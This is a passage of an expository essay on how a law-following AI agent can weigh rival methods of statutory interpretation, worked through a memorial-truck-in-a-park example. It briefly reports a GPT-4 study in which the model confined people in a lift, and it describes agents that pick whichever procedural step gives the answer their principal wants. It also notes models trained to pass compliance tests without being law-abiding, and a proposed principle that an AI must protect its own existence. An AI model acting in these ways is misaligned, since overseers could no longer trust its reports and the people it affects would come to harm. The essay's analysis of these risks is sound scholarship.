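| Dynamic interpretation | 1.30 | −1.14 | −0.16 |
| Weighted total | 0.00 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

Asking scores highest again, so the result doesn't depend on the original scores having shared a common unit. These figures use only the three options for the truck. A developer could equalise the variance over every decision the agent might face, but that would require far more scores. Gustafsson also argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation, the Borda rule and the favourite-theory rule can each recommend a series of choices that is worse than an alternative according to every theory.

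### A parliament of methods

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk that an option with hardly any support wins by luck.

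For the truck, the parliament would have 40 textualists, 30 purposivists, 5 intentionalists and 25 dynamic interpreters. Without a deal, the delegates would expect a 55 per cent chance of booking the truck and a 45 per cent chance of leaving it out. By their own scores, that lottery is worth 5.6 to the textualists and 6.85 to the purposivists. Suppose these two groups and the intentionalists agree to vote for asking the council, which gives that option 75 of the 100 votes, while the dynamic interpreters still vote to book the truck. The new lottery is worth 7.25 to the textualists and 8.5 to the purposivists, so both groups gain.

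This is probably what the parliament would choose, but Newberry and Ord give no formula that guarantees a particular deal. The bargaining needs no common scale, because each delegate compares options only by their own theory. Delegates can also trade across decisions, so textualists might give way on the truck in return for the purposivists' votes on an ordinance that textualists care about more. But if the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can miss such trades and make a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. Taking them all together makes the bargaining too complex to work out. An auditor would also probably find an imaginary negotiation much harder to check than a sum.

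### The chance of being lawful and the choice of what to do

The agent can use its credences for two purposes. One is to estimate how likely an act is to be lawful. Cox explains that if only one theory permits a ruling, the judge's probability that the ruling is permissible equals her credence in that theory. Purposivism and dynamic interpretation both permit the truck, so the agent's probability that booking it is lawful is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

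That figure assumes that the agent knows the facts and what each method implies. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the site lies outside the park, where the ban does not apply, the figure would rise to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.60. If instead there were a 20 per cent chance that textualism, properly applied, allows a truck on a pedestal, the figure would rise by 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08, to 0.63.

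The other purpose is to choose what to do, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the agent could not ask the council, it would leave the truck out, because that scores 6.65 and booking it scores 6.45, even though the booking is more likely lawful than not. The methods that forbid the truck have slightly less credence, but on these scores booking a forbidden truck is worse than leaving out a permitted one. Where a wrong decision would do less harm, the same 0.55 could support going ahead. For example, the agent could make an honest claim for a tax credit, because an official can still reject it. But it should not demolish a building on a 55 per cent chance that no law protects it.

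An agent that confuses these two uses could mislead people. Suppose the veterans explain that this will be their last ceremony. That makes a needless refusal worse, so it could reasonably change the scores, but it does not change the chance that the truck is lawful. The agent should still tell them that this chance is about 55 per cent.

An agent that follows the scores could also break the law for a large enough benefit. If booking the truck were worth 20 under purposivism and dynamic interpretation, its total would be 11.95 and the agent would book it, despite a 45 per cent chance that this is unlawful. A developer could prevent this with the same kind of limit as for predicted rulings, such as a chance of illegality below 20 per cent, and have the agent use the scores only to choose among the acts within that limit. Leaving the truck out and asking the council are lawful under all four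 methods, so both are within the limit, and the agent would ask the council because asking scores 8.20 and leaving the truck out scores 6.65.

The agent also has to explain its choice honestly. Cox (2025) observes in *Super-Dicta* that a rational judge who is unsure will often decide for reasons other than those given by the theory she favours. Cox (2026) has since brought this kind of uncertainty into the debate over replacing human judges with machines. The agent favours textualism, but a convinced textualist would not ask the council whether the ordinance allows the truck, because he would think the words already settle it. So the agent should tell the veterans that respectable ways of reading the ordinance give opposite answers, and that asking the council is an easy way to avoid a serious mistake. It should not tell them that the ordinance requires them to ask.

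## What are the objections to weighing methods?

The agent added up scores to reach its decision to ask the council, and somebody had to make up those scores. Cox admits that she made up hers for *Brown*, but she thinks such numbers still carry information, as a temperature scale does. If a textualist scores leaving the truck out at 10, asking at 9 and booking at 2, the scores show that asking is almost as good as the best option and that booking is far worse. Scores of 20, 18 and 4 would show the same judgment. The choice of scale does no harm while the agent uses one method, but it becomes a problem when the agent adds scores from several.

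### Comparing one method's points with another's

Philosophers call the lack of a common unit between theories the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and John Broome has described it as "devastating". The table shows the result if the agent multiplies every purposivist and dynamic score by the same number and leaves the other two methods' scores unchanged.

| Multiplier | Book it | Leave it out | Ask first | The agent's choice |
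|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 4.93 | 4.88 | Leave it out |
| 1 | 6.45 | 6.65 | 8.20 | Ask first |
| 2 | 11.95 | 8.80 | 12.35 | Ask first |
| 2.5 | 14.70 | 9.88 | 14.43 | Book it |

The agent books the truck if the multiplier is above about 2.3 and leaves it out if the multiplier is below 0.225. Asking is best between those values. That roughly tenfold range is reassuring, but no fact about the methods shows that the right multiplier lies inside it.

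Giving every method the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues propose, makes the multiplier irrelevant. If somebody multiplies purposivism's scores by 2.5, their standard deviation grows by the same factor, and dividing by it cancels the change. But this assumes that every method has equal stakes. If the agent equalises the variance one decision at a time, it also loses information about the size of the gaps between each method's scores. With only two options, the scores always become +1 and −1, whether the gap was large or small. An agent that couldn't ask the council would then decide by credence alone, and would book the truck by 0.55 to 0.45 even though the original scores favoured leaving it out. Equalising the variance over a large set of decisions preserves the difference between grave and trivial cases, but it still assumes that the methods have equal stakes across the whole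 set.

Some theories may have no scores to adjust. Cox points out that under some duty-based theories an act is either wrong or not. For other theories, she thinks refusing to attempt estimates shows a lack of creativity. She cites the economist Amartya Sen, who complained of his profession's "allergy" to comparing different people's welfare.

A better reply for an agent is that the developer can take only a verdict of lawful or unlawful from each method and specify the harms separately. Let *U* be the harm of booking the truck unlawfully and *R* the harm of refusing it needlessly. On the earlier credences, the expected harm is 0.45*U* for booking and 0.55*R* for refusing, so booking is better if *U* is less than about 1.22 times *R*. People will disagree about the ratio of *U* to *R*, but a town can debate whether an unlawful memorial is worse than a needlessly cancelled one without working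 out how many purposivist points equal a textualist point.

### Counting versions of a method

Splitting textualism in two can change which theory is the favourite, but it doesn't affect the weighted sum. Two versions with the same scores and a credence of 0.20 each contribute as much to the sum as one version with a credence of 0.40.

The problem comes back if the developer sets the credences by counting theories. Equal credence in the four methods gives textualism 25 per cent. If the developer instead lists all 512 possible versions of textualism alongside the other three methods and gives every entry equal credence, textualism gets 512 shares out of 515, or more than 99 per cent. The developer can avoid this by dividing credence among the broad methods first and then among the versions of each, but somebody still has to judge which theories belong together.

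Dividing a method into versions should sometimes change the answer. Suppose half of the credence in textualism goes to a version that reads the whole phrase as townspeople did in 1950 and lets the truck in, with the same scores as purposivism. Booking then has a higher total than asking, 8.05 to 8.00. This change is justified because the agent has learned that textualists could disagree about the truck. But the agent still shouldn't book if its developer has set a limit of 20 per cent on the chance of illegality, because that chance is now 25 per cent.

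A confident judge may deny having any doubts and say that a hard case merely led him to refine his textualism. Cox replies that the judge chose between versions of textualism he had not previously told apart, and could have chosen the wrong one.

### Where do the credences come from?

No experiment can measure the probability that purposivism is correct. Cox doesn't claim that anyone can know such credences precisely, but she thinks ranges can be enough. Suppose Diomedes, her originalist judge, puts his credence in originalism somewhere between 55 and 85 per cent. From his point of view, a ruling that only originalism permits has at least a 55 per cent chance of being permissible. Asking the council about the truck was best across a wide range of credences, so the developer needs only a rough estimate.

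Cox also expects a judge's credences in theories to fit her confidence about particular cases. A judge who is certain that *Brown* was right should give no credence to a theory that implies it was wrong. A developer could likewise lower its credence in any method that would let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he poisoned. This is of limited help because lawyers tend to be surest about cases in which all the serious methods agree.

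The credences shouldn't be based on how many judges use each method. If 60 per cent of judges were textualists, that would help an agent predict a ruling, but it wouldn't give textualism a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Asking the model how confident it is in each method is no better, since small changes in wording can reverse its answer. If the developer fixes the credences in advance, they at least stay the same when a principal rewords the request.

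### Extreme scores

A method that the agent considers almost certainly wrong can determine the result if its scores are extreme. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose the agent gives 2 per cent credence to an eccentric method that treats asking an official to excuse someone from a clear rule as a kind of corruption. Under this method, leaving the truck out scores 10 and the other two options score −70 each. The original four methods share the remaining 98 per cent in the same proportions as before.

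- Ask first: 0.98 × 8.20 − 0.02 × 70 = 6.64
- Leave it out: 0.98 × 6.65 + 0.02 × 10 = 6.72

The agent no longer asks the council.

A low-credence possibility should sometimes determine the decision, though. An engineer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse ought to close it. Cox would exclude implausible theories at the start, such as any theory that implies the Court should have upheld school segregation. For the theories that remain, the developer can limit the size of the scores. If every score must lie between 0 and 10, a method with 2 per cent credence can add at most 0.2 points to the gap between two options, which is too little to reverse asking's original lead of 1.55 points over leaving the truck out. The limit also protects the agent from a principal who invents a method on which refusing would be monstrous.

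The limit prevents the agent from recording that one act is a hundred times worse than another. Parking a truck unlawfully and demolishing a protected building might both score 0. A developer would need a separate safeguard for the most serious acts, such as accepting only a much lower chance of illegality.

### Doubts about the weighing rule

The agent may also be unsure how to weigh the methods. In the truck case, it would leave the truck out under the favourite-theory rule, book it under the weighted vote or the Borda rule, and ask under the expected-choiceworthiness rule. To weigh these rules against one another, the agent would need a further rule, which it may also doubt, and so on without end. Ted Lockhart considered the suggestion that the best way to avoid this problem is not to start weighing.

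He answers, and Cox agrees, that the same regress can arise in ordinary decisions about risk. People can doubt whether maximising expected value is the right way to handle uncertain facts, and they still find it worthwhile to improve their methods. Cox calls the objection "something of a cop-out", given that hardly anyone has yet tried to solve the problem for judges. The favourite-theory rule is open to the same regress, since one can doubt that rule too.

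This reply shows that the regress is no special reason to avoid weighing, but it leaves open which rule to use. For the truck, there is a fairly good way to choose. If the agent has scores it can defend, it should use the rule that takes account of them, because the other rules ignore them. In other cases the choice may be harder. Chelsea Rosenthal, whom Cox cites, argues that decision theory can't settle how we morally ought to approach moral uncertainty. Similarly, a developer can't use a formula to determine how much risk of illegality it may fairly impose on the people who live near the park.

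### Does the law already fix the method?

A lawyer may object that doubt about method is a legal question rather than a normative one. In *The Law of Interpretation*, Baude and Sachs (2017) argue that most current approaches either look to language or urge judges to make interpretive choices on policy grounds, and that both neglect the legal rules that already apply. According to a review in Jotwell, they think each legal system's principles of interpretation come from its own law. On this view, an agent that doubts whether to read the council's minutes should do more legal research rather than turn to moral philosophy.

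This objection succeeds where the law has clearly settled the method. Oregon's courts have ruled on when judges consider legislative history, so an agent there has no reason to average their approach with a theory they rejected. Elsewhere, it is less clear that such law exists. Gluck, whom Cox quotes, wrote in 2011 that it was "entirely unresolved" whether interpretive method is law, a judge's individual philosophy or something in between. According to a Jotwell review of Cox's earlier article, the United States may be especially prone to this doubt because politics influences who becomes a judge and judges have no centralised training, and better institutions might reduce it.

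A deeper objection is that an agent that researches the law of interpretation thoroughly may end up unsure about the nature of law. *What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?* (Greenberg, 2017) distinguishes legal standards from whatever fundamentally determines the content of the law. Rules of interpretation are themselves legal standards, so something more basic has to make them law, and theories such as H.L.A. Hart's and Dworkin's disagree about what that is. *Grounding Originalism* (Baude and Sachs, 2019) addresses the similar question of how practice can settle the method of interpretation when different theories of law give practice different roles.

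Even if Baude and Sachs are right, the agent still needs credences whenever its research is inconclusive, though these would then be degrees of belief about what the law is. The arithmetic would be the same, and the scores would be easier to compare because every possibility would concern the same question, whether the booking is legal.

Cox answers a related objection, that a good theory of law already tells judges what to do when in doubt, for example, to decide on the narrowest ground. She replies that such doctrines are part of the theories in dispute. If breaking the ordinance is a crime, the rule of lenity might help the veterans, but a textualist and a purposivist could disagree about whether the ordinance is ambiguous enough for the rule to apply. She also rejects the idea that a judge legally ought to do whatever she believes is right, because then no sincere judge could be wrong,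 including one who upheld segregation before *Brown*.

### Philosophers who think moral doubt is irrelevant

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. Harman reasons that if people ought to act on their own moral beliefs, someone who sincerely holds a terrible moral view would seem to have an excuse for acting on it, and she thinks false moral beliefs are no excuse.

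Her premise fits the law well, since ignorance of the law is usually no excuse either. An agent that sincerely followed the wrong method would still have booked an illegal truck. But her conclusion doesn't carry over, because the purpose of weighing is to make serious mistakes less likely, not to excuse them. An agent that will have no excuse for a mistake has more reason to take precautions.

Brian Weatherson objects that someone who aims to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, makes a fetish of morality. He thinks a good person would care directly about things like a friend's welfare. Cox replies that a judge does nothing comparably wrong by aiming to do whatever a judge ought to do. Her reply is even stronger for a law-following AI, because its developer wants it to obey the law whatever the law turns out to be. Nobody would think better of the AI if it obeyed the park ordinance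 only because it cared about quiet parks.

### Can the agent say what it is doing?

In *Super-Dicta*, Cox argues that a judge who decides by weighing her doubts usually can't disclose the weighing in her opinion without defeating her own purpose. Suppose she writes that the truck may stay because there is a 55 per cent chance that the ordinance allows it. A textualist thinks the ordinance forbids the truck and a purposivist thinks it doesn't, but neither thinks the truck's legality depends on that chance. She wanted to get the law right, but her opinion is wrong under every method she takes seriously.

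Some theories might rate this candid opinion only slightly below a confident one. Cox replies that the candid opinion is a separate option with its own score. The judge should issue it only if its score is the highest, but then it can't truthfully say that she is ruling this way because the confident opinion scored highest. A corrected explanation would explain why she is disclosing her doubts, which isn't what she set out to explain. Even if she solved this problem, the legal test would depend on how confident one judge had been on one day. Cox concludes that when judges respond rationally to this kind of doubt, their opinions can be transparent or objective, but not both.

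Most of this problem doesn't apply to an agent. Cox notes that people making moral choices, unlike judges, generally don't have to give reasons and aren't bound by any they do give. When the agent tells the veterans that it is unsure, it describes its own doubts without setting a rule for later cases. That statement is acceptable under every method, so the agent can ask the council and honestly explain why.

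The agent does face a milder version of the judge's problem. Because copies of it answer similar questions in many towns, people may start to treat its published limit on risk as a rule of law. The veterans might also show the council the 55 per cent figure as though it were a legal opinion, so the agent should always give the competing readings along with the figure. An agent that drafts opinions for a court would face the judge's problem in full.

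The argument also matters for training. If rational judges leave out their doubts, their opinions will sound more certain than the judges were. James Macleod, whom Cox cites, found an average of only 2.43 assertions of uncertainty per 10,000 words of judicial opinions. A model trained on those opinions could easily come to sound just as certain, and tell the veterans that the ordinance plainly forbids the truck even if it assigned that a probability of 45 per cent.

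## Who should set the method, and how can it be built into an agent?

The agent needed credences, scores and a limit on risk before it could decide to ask the council about the truck. So far, choosing them has been the developer's job. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) explains what can go wrong when people make such choices for a machine in advance. Cox thinks it is dangerous to build a machine version of Hercules, Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge of superhuman ability, while we are unsure what he should do.

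### Why fixing the aim in advance can backfire

Cox answers people who say that nobody has a right to a human decision, only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Her argument has four steps.

1. To build a machine that decides cases, developers usually have to give it rules or an objective.
2. They are unsure which theory of judging is correct.
3. The obvious solution is to pick the likeliest theory and build it in.
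4. The machine will then ignore every other theory, even when a rational judge with the same doubts would take the others into account.

Suppose the veterans would be equally happy with a site inside the park or one just outside the gate. Dynamic interpretation allows both sites, while textualism allows only the second. An agent built to follow dynamic interpretation might choose either, even though the site outside the gate is lawful under both methods. The agent would also ignore how serious a mistake would be under the methods it leaves out. And if a neighbour pointed out a fact that mattered only under one of those methods, the agent would have no reason to consider it.

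Cox distinguishes this problem from the better-known one of getting a machine to do what people want. In her example from a children's television show, children tell "Daddy Robot" to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and he puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but gave the wrong instruction. A developer who is unsure whether to choose textualism or purposivism could regret even a perfectly clear instruction.

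Cox still thinks people can decide some things in advance. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to think about it on the road. But a rule about squirrels may work badly for kangaroos. She calls the question of how much to settle at once the "scope of choice", and admits that she has no general answer. Similarly, a developer can safely settle in advance how an agent should treat a request to drive a car across the grass, but a rule made for that case may work badly for the memorial truck.

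### Does the argument apply to language models?

Cox applies her argument both to machines that follow written rules and to machines trained to pursue an objective, because in both cases people settle many decisions at once. A language model that reasons in words is harder to classify. If the developer tells it to use textualism and it obeys, the developer has made the mistake Cox describes. Telling it to weigh four methods and ask when in doubt fixes only the credences and the limit on risk. Those could be wrong too, but asking the council was the best option across a wide range of credences.

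The problem also arises when a model has no instructions about method. He and colleagues had GPT-4 control an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm. GPT-4 shut a couple inside to keep them safe after it was told of a deadly virus and a lockdown. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there had become the greater risk, though nobody had told it to balance harms in this way.

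In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the constitutional questions from two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. Both models reversed themselves every time the researchers raised a standard counterargument, the kind any first-year law student could come up with. A model that gives in to every argument handles doubt no better than one that ignores them all. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not change their answers so easily.

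A developer can reduce both risks by having the agent treat new facts differently from new arguments about method. If the veterans show that their site lies outside the park, the agent should change its answer at once. If they offer a new argument for purposivism, the agent should pass it on to whoever maintains the credences and keep the same method for the rest of the conversation. The argument may be good, but a principal who wants the truck should not be the one to judge it.

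### Who should choose?

Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which AI can move value judgments to another person or another stage of a decision but can't remove them. For example, a judge who asks a chatbot for a ruling has moved some of the judgment to whoever worded the question and to the company that trained the model. Similarly, a few employees of one company could end up choosing the interpretive method, which thousands of clerks, lawyers and judges now choose separately. Their choice would govern millions of acts, mostly by people who had never heard of it.

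*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the interpretive method among the design decisions for an agent that follows the law. It asks whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law applies, but doesn't ask who should choose the method. The table compares five candidates for that role, including the deployer, which is the business or public body that puts the agent to work.

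| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test how each version of the model reads | Has no public mandate |
| Deployer | Knows the local work and local rules | Can pick the method that permits what it wants |
| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | May take years to act |
| Regulator | Can inspect models and revise its rules fairly quickly | May have written the rules that the agent has to read |
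| Court | Has the final say on what a statute requires | Acts only when somebody brings a case |

The legislature has the best claim to set the method. Several American courts have resisted legislated interpretation rules because they think interpretation belongs to judges, but that objection is much weaker against a rule for private agents, which exercise no judicial power. Such a rule could still cause trouble if it made agents read statutes differently from the courts, so a legislature should normally tell agents to use whatever method the courts use.

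If neither the legislature nor the courts have settled the method, the developer will have to set a default, because an agent with no instructions still interprets rules in some way. The deployer should be able to make the agent more cautious, for example by lowering the amount of risk it may take, but not to choose its method. Otherwise a delivery company could pick whichever method suits it for each rule, such as textualism for its drones and purposivism for its parking fines.

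A developer could also consult the public. He et al. describe an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for an Anthropic model and voted on them. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements. Some conflicted, and some were not serious, such as one saying that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. He et al. object that the process lacked the safeguards of lawmaking, such as elections and judicial review. A developer could still learn from consultation how people rank the harm of an unlawful memorial against that of a needless refusal, but the result would not have the authority of law.

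### Publishing the choice

Developers already write rules for how their models should handle conflicting instructions. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for Claude gave little guidance on how to resolve conflicts between its values. The company tried to fix this in a 2026 revision. The article criticizes companies for making many of these decisions with little public scrutiny. It proposes giving outsiders a right to see the specifications and system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary, and making the legal design choices visible too.

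A developer would need to publish at least the ranked list of choices within each interpretive method, the credences, the limit on risk and the date of each change. The neighbours could then object to something specific, such as a limit of 20 per cent for acts that affect a public park. Publication also helps people who want to exploit the method, but secrecy would do little to stop them.

Publishing a method doesn't show that the agent follows it, so *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also suggests independent tests before and after release, and public reports of cases in which an agent broke the law. It warns that developers may train models to pass the tests without making them more law-abiding in general. Testers could make this harder by keeping some test cases secret.

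### Naming a method in the instructions

The simplest way to build in a method is to name it in the system prompt. This usually makes different models agree more, though they still disagree a good deal. It also costs less and takes less time than training the method into the model, and a developer can change the prompt on the day a court changes its method. A developer could combine the two by training the model to follow any of several well-specified methods and then specifying in the prompt which one applies.

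### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

Another approach is to reword the rule instead of changing how the model interprets it. A study by He and colleagues took five of the rules they had adapted from Anthropic's constitution and simulated a panel of twelve interpreters by giving one model, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different interpretive strategies. They gave a smaller model a few conversations that had divided the panel and had it propose ten new wordings of the rule. They kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became negligible. In another version, they trained the smaller model with a reward that rose when the panel agreed and fell when the new wording strayed too far from the old one.

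The table shows the average disagreement under the best new wording of each rule, measured on 5,000 conversations that the researchers did not use when rewriting the rules.

| Subject of the rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
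| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If twelve interpreters split eleven to one, the entropy is about 0.41. So the original rule on threats to humanity caused about as much disagreement as if one interpreter had dissented in every conversation. The new wording reduced that to the equivalent of one dissent in about every twelve conversations.

Some of this agreement may come from the new wordings requiring less. The original privacy rule said that a reply must "respect" everyone's privacy, and the new one says that it must not "infringe upon" it. A soup recipe clearly doesn't infringe upon anyone's privacy, but it is odd to ask whether it respects privacy. Seven people checked the new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions in the table. A lawyer might disagree, because a duty to respect something can require action and a ban on infringing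 it usually doesn't. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a new wording matches what the rule's author intended.

The method suits a developer's own rules, including its written list of choices within textualism. An agent can't use it on the park ordinance, because only the council can change the ordinance. The agent could suggest clearer wording, but interpreters would almost all agree about the truck under either "no driving in the park" or "no vehicles in the park, moving or parked", and the two wordings would lead to opposite results. Choosing between them is the same decision the interpreters faced, and here the council has to make it.

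### Acting on the best-supported reading

Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, tells the story of a guard robot that a homeowners' association instructs to enforce the rule "No vehicles in the park". The robot throws a child's toy car out of the park. After several changes to its rules and software, it blocks an ambulance. It also turns away half of a group of mini-moped riders because it is 50.01 per cent confident that their mopeds are vehicles, and ignores the other half because it is only 49.99 per cent confident about theirs.

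Licato proposes that a robot should act on the interpretation supported by the best arguments. It would list arguments for and against each reading, sorted into types such as ordinary meaning, precedent, analogy, purpose and the drafters' intention. It would then look for the reading whose supporting arguments are minimally defeasible, which roughly means hardest to defeat with new information or a counterargument. The arguments should also fit past decisions and guide future ones.

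Reasons are better than a bare score mainly because the next person can use them. Suppose a charity whose members ride noisy scooters gets an exception for its annual picnic, and a second charity asks for one the next day. If the first exception rested on the value of charity, the second group should probably get one too. If it rested on residents being able to put up with noise one day a year, the robot can refuse. If a reason later turns out to be false, somebody can also trace which decisions depended on it.

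Licato wrote that the AI of the time could not produce such lists consistently. Today's language models write them easily, so the harder problem is weighing the arguments. For the truck, the arguments split two against two, as the methods did. Licato acknowledges that one can also argue about how to combine conflicting arguments, but those disputes are largely the ones between textualists and their opponents. An agent with this design therefore still needs a method, or credences in several methods.

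The list may also fail to show why the agent acted, as often happened with the written reasoning of the models Nunes and colleagues tested. Licato counts persuasiveness as one part of an argument's quality, but training a model to be persuasive is risky because it could learn to win over the town clerk with a bad argument. Testers should instead check whether the agent's answer changes when they remove the fact its main argument depends on.

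### An ordered procedure

The following procedure, which none of these authors proposes, combines their designs with the evidence about courts and legislatures. The agent first finds out which jurisdiction's law applies and whether a court has already ruled on the same provision. If a ruling settles the question, the agent follows it.

1. **Legislated rule.** If the legislature has said how to read its statutes, the agent follows that rule, unless the highest court has openly rejected it.
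2. **Binding method.** If the highest court has a method that binds other judges, the agent uses it for whatever the legislature left open.
3. **Predicted ruling.** If judges using those rules could still disagree, the agent estimates how likely an honest highest court would be to find the act illegal. It goes ahead only if that chance is below its published limit.
4. **Weighing.** If there is too little evidence for a prediction, the agent estimates the chance of illegality from its credences in the methods, and applies the same limit.
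5. **Asking a human.** If the act is over the limit, or the estimate is shaky and a mistake would be serious, the agent asks someone with authority over the question. If nobody can answer in time, it declines and explains why.

The order of the steps gives priority to public bodies over the developer. It also limits how much the developer has to decide in advance, which partly answers Cox's objection. She points to recent AI research on machines that start out unsure of a person's aim and learn to act cautiously and ask questions. Step 5 applies the same idea to law. An agent can go straight to that step when asking is quick and the act would be hard to undo.

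### The truck in Connecticut and Oregon

Assume that both states read town ordinances as they read statutes, and that no court has ruled on memorial trucks.

In Connecticut, the agent's first step leads it to section 1-2z, which bars outside evidence if the text is plain and the result is neither absurd nor unworkable. Keeping a truck out of a park meets the second condition, but Connecticut's justices often disagree about whether a text is plain, so the agent predicts how the court would rule. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the court would find "vehicle" plain and exclude the truck. If it found the word ambiguous, it would consider the aim of quiet and safety and read the minutes, which show that the council meant to exclude military displays. Suppose it would then rule against the truck 60 per cent of the time. The total chance that it would find the truck illegal is 0.70 +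 0.30 × 0.60, or 88 per cent.

In Oregon, the legislature lets judges decide how much weight to give legislative history, so the agent moves to the second step and uses the court's own framework. The judges would look at the text in context and at any minutes a party offers, and the veterans' neighbours would offer these. Both the text and the minutes count against the truck, so the risk is at least as high as in Connecticut.

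The two states differ more if the minutes show that military displays were welcome. A Connecticut judge who finds the text plain still can't read them. If a judge who did read them would rule against the truck only 10 per cent of the time, the risk in Connecticut is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 73 per cent. An Oregon judge has to consider the minutes and might then notice a second reasonable meaning of "vehicle". If that reduces the chance that the judge finds only one possible meaning to 50 per cent, the risk in Oregon is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 55 per cent.

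In all four cases, an agent with a limit of 20 per cent refuses to book the truck and asks the council. Its advice should still differ from case to case, because veterans in Oregon with helpful minutes have a reasonable argument to take to a judge if the council says no. These percentages are guesses, but the agent would refuse unless they were badly wrong.

### Where the procedure could fail

Even with a fixed method, an agent under pressure from its principal could choose the step that gives the answer its principal wants. It might call a text unclear to escape the first two steps, then call the evidence too thin for a prediction so that it could use its own credences. The developer should have the agent record the step where it stopped and why, and test whether rewording a request changes that step.

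Asking a human can also become a formality. If copies of the agent send a town clerk fifty questions a week, each with a well-written draft answer, the clerk may start approving them unread. Cox cites research showing that people who work alongside machines can lose the skills they need for unusual cases. The clerk may also lack the power to make an exception, in which case an email approving one won't protect the veterans from a fine. The agent has to check who can give permission, which may itself be a question of interpretation.

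Finally, the procedure determines what a law requires, not whether anyone should obey it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* holds that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, but that the answer is less clear for laws that are merely unfair, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. Letting an agent choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, so a developer needs a separate, very narrow rule for when the agent should refuse to carry out an unjust law.
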